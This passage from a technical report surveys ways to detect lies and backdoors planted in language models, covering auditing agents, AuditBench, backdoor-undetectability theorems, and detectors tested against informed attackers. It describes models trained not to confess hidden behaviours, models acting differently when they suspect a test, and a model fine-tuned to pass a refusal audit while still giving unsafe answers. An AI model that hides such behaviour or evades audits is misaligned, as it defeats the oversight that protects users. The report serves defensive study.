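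A tester can improve the chance of finding the lie by listing likely targets, because attackers have reasons for choosing a subject. A hospital could list the drugs it prescribes, and a school the events on its history syllabus. Suppose a tester lists 200 subjects and asks 20 questions about each, and the model lies on 30% of the questions about its target. If the target is on the list, the probability that the questions miss the lie is 0.7²⁰, which is less than 0.1%. The result then depends almost entirely on whether the list includes the target. If there is an 80% chance that it does, these 4,000 prompts find the lie about 80% of the time. Asking five questions per subject would take only 1,000 prompts and still find it 67% of the time. Once the tester has asked a reasonable number of questions about each subject, adding subjects improves detection more than adding questions.

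A tester can give every prompt to both the suspect model and a clean original, then examine only the answers that differ. This filters out many honest mistakes, because the two models usually share them. However, many answers will also differ after a legitimate fine-tune, and the tester still has to ask about the subject of the lie.

Comparing probabilities can also reduce the number of prompts needed. Suppose an edit changes the model's answer on 1 prompt in 10,000 but noticeably shifts its word probabilities on 1 in 100. About 300 prompts then give a 95% chance of seeing the shift. Bulut's output comparison relied on this kind of shift to flag backdoors without their triggers. Not every edit shifts the probabilities this much, though. Tanveer's altered Phi-2 barely differed from the original on ordinary prompts.

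If no test prompt contains the trigger, p is zero, and the tester won't find the lie however many prompts they use. When the trigger is an ordinary circumstance, such as the user's name or the time of day, the tester can vary these details and combine several in one prompt. The tester can't cover secret phrases this way, because five words drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 can form 10²⁰ phrases.

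### Asking the model whether it lied

A tester could also ask the model directly whether it has lied. When Hopkins and colleagues tried this on the lies they had collected, Qwen3-235B distinguished lies from honest answers almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.98–0.99. Gemma 3 27B scored between 0.46 and 0.80, depending on the type of lie and the wording, and smaller models did little better than chance. Models generally did better when the researchers presented the conversation as another AI's and asked whether that AI had lied.

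Hopkins and colleagues trained Gemma 3 models for the task on half the types of lie. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on those types but reached only 0.70–0.75 on the others.

In November 2025, Anthropic published a comparison of methods for detecting lies and for getting dishonest models to tell the truth. *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, a summary from DAIR.AI, reports that simple methods worked best across the comparison's five settings. Fine-tuning on general examples of honesty raised the share of honest answers from 27% to 65%. Models that judged their own statements in a separate conversation detected lies with an AUROC of 0.82–0.88.

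Someone who holds the weights of a suspect model could use both methods by fine-tuning a copy for honesty, asking it the same questions and investigating any answer that changed. But about a third of the answers in Anthropic's comparison were still not honest after this training, so an unchanged answer would be weak evidence that the original answer was honest.

Both methods also work only if the model still knows the truth. A model that has come to believe the Gagarin story will honestly deny lying. Qwen's high scores may not carry over to targeted lies, because many of the test conversations contained a visible motive for lying, such as the threat of shutdown. The judge has no such clue when the model answers a plain question falsely. An unrelated model would be a safer judge, since it can draw on its own knowledge of the subject.

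### Agents that audit fine-tuned models

AI agents can follow up suspicious answers with further questions. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, tested how well an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 could recognise hostile fine-tuning. They made eight hostile versions of OpenAI's GPT models and five benign ones. Some of the hostile versions answered harmful requests only in a cipher or after a trigger. The agent could question both the original and the fine-tuned model, read the training data, run a set of harmful requests and write code. It gave each model a risk score from 0 to 10, and the researchers repeated every audit 20 times.

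The table shows the share of hostile audits detected at two false positive rates, as percentages.

| What the agent could use | 1% false positives | 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4 | 6.9 |
| A fixed set of harmful requests | 19.4 | 29.4 |
| The training data | 23.1 | 43.1 |
| Everything except code | 4.2 | 59.5 |
| Everything | 56.2 | 60.1 |

Questioning the model was almost useless on its own, even though the agent could compare it with a clean original. The agent found triggers and learned ciphers by reading the training data, then used them in its questions. In one attack, only 1% of the data was harmful, and the agent succeeded after other models had summarised the whole dataset.

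The 56.2% figure is uncertain because each set of tools had only 100 benign audits, so a 1% false positive rate corresponds to a single false alarm. Removing the ability to run code cut detection from 56.2% to 4.2% at that rate, but hardly changed it at the 5% rate. A few high scores for benign models probably caused most of that drop. Some of those scores reflected real changes in the models, because benign fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals.

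People who download a fine-tuned model rarely get its training data, so the first row of the table is closest to their position. That row's result may understate what they could achieve, because the agent could not ask follow-up questions in the same conversation and its audits lasted about 20 turns. Also, Egler and colleagues were looking for harmful compliance rather than lies.

### AuditBench

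*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared more ways of questioning a model and looking inside it. The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours by training a rank-64 LoRA adapter on either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour. They then merged this with a second adapter that taught the model not to confess. The 14 behaviours, two ways of teaching them and two ways of training against confession produced 56 models, all altered by low-rank changes.

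Several of the behaviours resemble tampering with honesty. One model subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, another invents citations about AI safety, and a third agrees with users who are wrong. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended every investigation with ten guesses, and succeeded if any of them described the behaviour.

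With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations. Adding a tool that gave the model many pieces of raw text to continue, outside the usual chat format, raised success to 58.0%, the best result of any addition. A tool that made the model write the user's next message reached 53.2%, and one that supplied the first words of the model's reply reached 51.6%. For all three tools, another language model wrote a varied set of prompts. When the agent wrote the prompts itself, these techniques did no better than chat.

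Tools that used the model's internals did worse. They worked best on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, where the five tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat and 86.6% for raw text continuation. On models with the stronger training against confession, they did worse than chat by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on average. Steering the model towards honesty cut overall success to 22.3%, because the steered model often admitted to faults it didn't have and the agent followed these false leads.

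The result doesn't show that questioning works better than every kind of inspection, because none of the internal tools compared the model with a clean original. An earlier agent that had activation differences did far better than one that could only ask questions. The best-performing tools also require a way to feed the model raw text or make it write the user's side of a conversation. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can do this, but many commercial services don't allow it.

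One AuditBench behaviour comes close to a lie told to chosen users: the model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this through chat, and the internal tools didn't help. When it made the model write users' messages, some of the imaginary users claimed to work for Anthropic. The agent then tested how the model treated people from different companies. It identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the model trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the one trained on conversations. Both models had received the weaker training against confession. A defender can therefore sometimes discover a condition that the prepared questions didn't cover.

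That success depended on the adapter having learned from examples or descriptions of such users, which the model could then reproduce. An edit computed from a formula, as in ROME, may leave no such examples or descriptions to recover. On the hardest AuditBench models, which were trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confession, average success was 22.2%, and no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points.

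All 56 models had a hidden behaviour, so AuditBench doesn't measure how often the agent would wrongly report one in a clean model. An agent that must always make ten guesses would list ten possible hidden behaviours even for a clean model.

### Models that suspect a test

A model might behave better when it recognises a test than it does in use. *Smarter models lie less* raises this as a pessimistic explanation for high MASK scores. Frontier models do sometimes say they suspect they are being tested. Ren and colleagues tried to limit the problem in MASK by having people write the scenarios and by avoiding names that make a prompt look artificial, such as "ABC Company".

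Whether a question looks like a test matters less for a narrow edit to an open-weight model than for a model that has learned to deceive on its own. An edit tied to a subject can take effect whenever that subject comes up, whoever is asking and whether or not the question is a test. If the underlying model answers more honestly when a question looks like a test, the clean original should too, so comparing the edited model with the original would still be informative. But Sheshadri and colleagues note that researchers have deliberately built models that detect evaluations, so an edit that depends on detecting them can't be ruled out.

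The tester's best protection is to replay real customer conversations. A model's output depends on its weights, its input and its sampling settings, so if the tester replays a conversation word for word, with the same system prompt and no access to outside tools, the model has no way to distinguish the replay from ordinary use. The tester can then check the answers or compare them with those of a clean original. Replays cover only questions that customers have already asked, so for a new product the tester still has to guess the questions.

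## Whether detection survives an informed attacker

An attacker who has read about these checks may design an edit to pass them. Theorists have studied whether any detector could catch such an edit, but their results cover models very unlike an edited Llama. Only a few experiments have tested detectors against an attacker who knows how they work.

### What the 2022 theorem says

Goldwasser and colleagues define an undetectable backdoor by how well a detector can tell backdoored models from honestly trained ones. The detector receives a model that is equally likely to come from an honest training procedure or from an attacker's version of that procedure, and has to say which. If it is right with probability p, its advantage is |2p − 1|. Random guessing gives an advantage of 0, and being right 56% of the time gives 0.12. A backdoor is undetectable if the advantage of every efficient detector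 shrinks towards zero as the problem grows. A detector is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

If the detector can only query the model, the theorem covers any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Without the attacker's key, no efficient procedure can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. Someone who reads the weights still can't find such an input efficiently, but can discover that the model has a backdoor. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) say in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that this would be easy.

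When the detector has full access (the architecture, every weight and the training data), the theorem covers only two kinds of network, each with a single hidden layer of random features. For one kind, it assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, as does much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers. For the other, it assumes that sparse principal component analysis is hard, which here means detecting a faint pattern in only a few of many noisy coordinates.

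A backdoor can be undetectable without giving the attacker much power. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that in the lattice-based case, someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model even more effectively than those found with the key.

### How far later theory reaches

The most direct extension to language models is *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024), which proves that a backdoor can be undetectable even to someone with full access to the model, if the honest developer also obfuscates the model before release. This obfuscation rewrites a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. For language models, the proof also assumes a way of hiding messages in ordinary-looking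 text. The paper describes its constructions as purely theoretical, and developers of models such as Llama and Qwen do not obfuscate the weights in this way.

Draguns and colleagues put a backdoor into a transformer language model. No efficient defender can trigger it, even with access to the weights. Eggen and colleagues note that the backdoor is not fully undetectable, since a defender may still be able to tell that it is there.

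Other extensions move closer to ordinary networks but not to language models. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that even a detector with unlimited computing power can gain almost no advantage on certain deep networks, whose first layer must be a random matrix that training never changes. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) covers edits to already trained image classifiers. Eggen and colleagues also study image classifiers but only conjecture that their backdoors are undetectable.

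### What the theorems leave out

These theorems don't show that a lie about an ordinary subject can be hidden. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that an undetectable backdoor can affect only a vanishing share of ordinary inputs. If a model lies whenever someone asks about vaccines, any tester who asks about vaccines and knows the answer will catch the lie. The theorems are more relevant to lies activated by a secret trigger, but then someone who holds the key has to get the trigger into the user's prompt.

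These theorems also show only that some backdoors are undetectable, not that a given edit is. The effect of a rank-one change depends on a single number, aᵀz, computed from the layer's input, which seems to leave little room for a cryptographic secret. The theorems neither show nor rule out that such a change to an existing language model can be undetectable.

The full-access theorems are about whether a file could have come from honest training. A defender with a clean original can instead check which numbers have changed.

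For trained image classifiers, Choudhary and colleagues prove that a detector can't efficiently distinguish the backdoored classifier from a copy of the original with random noise added to its weights. Eggen and colleagues object that nobody would normally produce such a copy. Choudhary and colleagues argue that the noisy copy gives the same answers as the original, so any sound detector would have to pass it. That is a good reply if the defender has only the suspect file. But a defender who also has the original would see that both the backdoored classifier and the noisy copy differ from it, and could reject either one without knowing whether it contained a backdoor.

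If someone extended the theorems to language models, they would matter most for third-party fine-tunes and insider tampering, where comparing files is not enough to tell whether a model is compromised.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

If detection can fail, a defender might try to remove any backdoor without looking for it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs people can't see and does no harm if there are none.

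One of its examples is a program P that adds and subtracts numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y without knowing which inputs P gets wrong, the user picks a random number u, uses P to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses P to add the two results. With n = 10, x = 3, y = 4 and u = 5, the steps give 8, 9 and then 7, which is correct. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, so the user repeats the procedure with new random numbers and takes the most common result. With 101 repetitions, the chance that wrong answers form a majority is about 1%.

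The method works because addition lets the user replace one question with several random ones. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* proves similar results for cases where the true answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain other simple functions. In the basic linear case, the number of queries does not grow with the number of input variables, but the possible error does. The paper calls its results preliminary evidence that such methods could work on real models.

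It's hard to see how to apply this to a question such as who first walked on the moon, because nobody knows how to turn it into random, unrelated questions whose answers combine to give the right name. Rephrasing the question isn't enough, because a good ROME edit also changes the answers to paraphrases. The paper similarly criticises defences that average a model's answers over inputs close to the original, since an attacker can corrupt all of those answers too.

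Further training does not reliably remove a backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can build a network whose weights ordinary gradient-based training will not change. In the experiments by Choudhary and colleagues, fine-tuning weakened the backdoors inconsistently. A defender who has a clean copy of the original model can more simply use that instead.

### When detection is possible in principle

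*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center, 2024) studies an easier task, in which the defender only has to judge one input at a time. The task is set up as a game in which the attacker knows the defender's method and chooses the original model. The trigger is then drawn at random, and the attacker must change the model's answer to it while changing at most a share ε of the model's answers overall. The defender receives either the original model with a random input or the altered model with the trigger, and has to say which. If the attacker could choose the trigger, defence would be impossible in this game because the original and altered models would be interchangeable.

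With unlimited computing power, the defender can be almost certain of winning only if ε is much smaller than 1/d. Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which models of the given kind can produce every combination of yes-or-no answers. For a network with billions of parameters, d is probably in the billions. A lie on one prompt in 10,000 would then be far too common for this guarantee to apply.

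A defender with limited computing power can win whenever an efficient algorithm can learn models of that kind from examples. There is no efficient defence for general programs of reasonable size if one-way functions and the kind of obfuscation described above exist.

Decision trees are an encouraging exception because the defender can inspect them without learning anything from examples. A decision tree applies yes-or-no tests to its input until it reaches an answer. If the inputs are random bits, a particular answer 30 tests deep comes up about once in a billion times. A tree with 1,000 possible answers therefore reaches one at least that deep less than once in a million times, so an input that leads to one is suspicious. Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it examines how the model reached its answer. They would like similar methods for other models but have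 few examples. Their guarantees also don't carry over directly to targeted lies, because an attacker who wants a model to lie about vaccines chooses the subject.

Kaneko also links learning to defence, arguing that a defender with enough labelled examples can learn a poisoned model's trigger rule. Experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters fit this. When the trigger rule depended on one secret position in the input, the attacker's success rose together with the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule. When the rule was cryptographically hard to learn, both stayed at chance. For one family of rules, an existing search method produced labels good enough for the defender to learn rules of up to moderate complexity, though with those labels the defender needed more examples than the attacker.

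### Which detectors have faced an informed attacker

Checksums, signatures and comparisons with a clean original can detect changes to the weights even if the attacker knows the method. Methods for working out what a change does aren't guaranteed to work against an informed attacker.

Of the methods that inspect a model's internals, Hurtado's audit for removed refusals has had the clearest test against someone who knew it. The audit adds two standardised scores. One compares how far apart harmful and harmless prompts are in the activations of the suspect model and a clean reference. The other is the share of the weight difference that lies in its strongest direction,

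σ₁²/(σ₁² + σ₂² + …),

averaged over the matrices examined. This share is 1 for a pure rank-one edit.

Hurtado first tried the audit on 57 public uncensored models and 37 benign fine-tunes, merges and chat models. The table shows the results of setting the threshold with each model family left out in turn.

| Method | Uncensored models flagged (%) | Benign models flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both scores | 90 | 11 |
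| Activation score only | 83 | 27 |
| Weight score only | 72 | 11 |
| Messenger's scanner, with a clean reference | 42 | 20 |
| Messenger's scanner, without a reference | 35 | 6 |

Hurtado also tested the audit with a mistaken reference, comparing an abliterated Qwen3 chat model with the pretrained base instead of the original chat model. The weight score fell from 1.0 to 0.77, which was still enough for detection.

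Hurtado then acted as the attacker and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to pass the audit. The model passed, although it gave unsafe answers to all 20 harmful prompts held back for testing. Its general knowledge score barely changed, from 59% to 58%, while its school mathematics score fell from 57% to 51%. Six ordinary fine-tunes of Qwen models kept high weight scores, so this kind of evasion seems to need deliberate effort.

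This shows that an informed attacker can beat the audit, but not how often. One person built both the detector and the attack, and the attack was tested on only one small model. The attack also concerned refusals, so it doesn't show whether a model that tells a targeted lie could pass a similar audit. Hurtado also cites experiments in which models evaded activation monitors.

The evidence for other detectors is weaker. Messenger's 14 models were public releases, none of them made to defeat the scanner. The tests described earlier of WeightWatch (Zhong and Raghunathan) and EditScope (Youssef and colleagues) used known training and editing methods rather than edits designed to escape detection. So did the tests of Bulut's one-page summaries, Tanveer's Neural Sentinel and Microsoft's trigger scanner.

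Some detectors fail even when no one is trying to evade them. EditScope failed on AlphaEdit, and the Activation Difference Lens failed on mixed training data. EditScope did generalize well to MEND, which uses a trained network to compute its edits.

AuditBench comes closest to testing whether questioning works against an informed attacker. It trained its models not to confess, but did not train them against each auditing tool in turn. The evidence from image classifiers is discouraging, as Choudhary and colleagues tried three existing detectors on their backdoored classifiers and found an average advantage of only 0.12.

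### What a fair test would need

One team should build the detectors and another should make the edits, because a researcher who does both may overlook the same weakness in each role. The attackers should see the detectors' code and have a stated budget. They should choose the subjects and falsehoods without telling the defenders, who could otherwise tune their method to those particular lies.

An edit should count as a successful evasion only if the model still deceives. The model should give the chosen falsehood in response to new phrasings, show in other contexts that it still holds the correct belief, and keep its general abilities. Otherwise an attacker could succeed with an edit too weak to matter.

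The defenders should set their false positive rate in advance, using benign models that the test will not reuse. By the same arithmetic as for test prompts, they would need about 300 benign models with no false alarms to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. With Hurtado's 37 benign models, even a result with no false alarms would have shown only that the rate was below about 8%.

The benign models also need to include difficult cases. Hurtado notes that the audit's benign set contained no models with strengthened refusals, which could also produce a high weight score. A test for planted lies should include benign ROME edits that correct outdated facts. To tell these edits from planted lies, defenders would have to identify which answer had changed and check whether the new one was true.

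The organisers should run the test both with and without an authenticated clean original, and report the results separately. They should then let the defenders study the edits they missed, revise their detectors and test them on new edits from the attackers, because a repair that catches only the first round's edits would be of little use. The organisers could publish the detection rates but withhold the weights of the models that evaded detection, as Hurtado did with the model that passed the audit.
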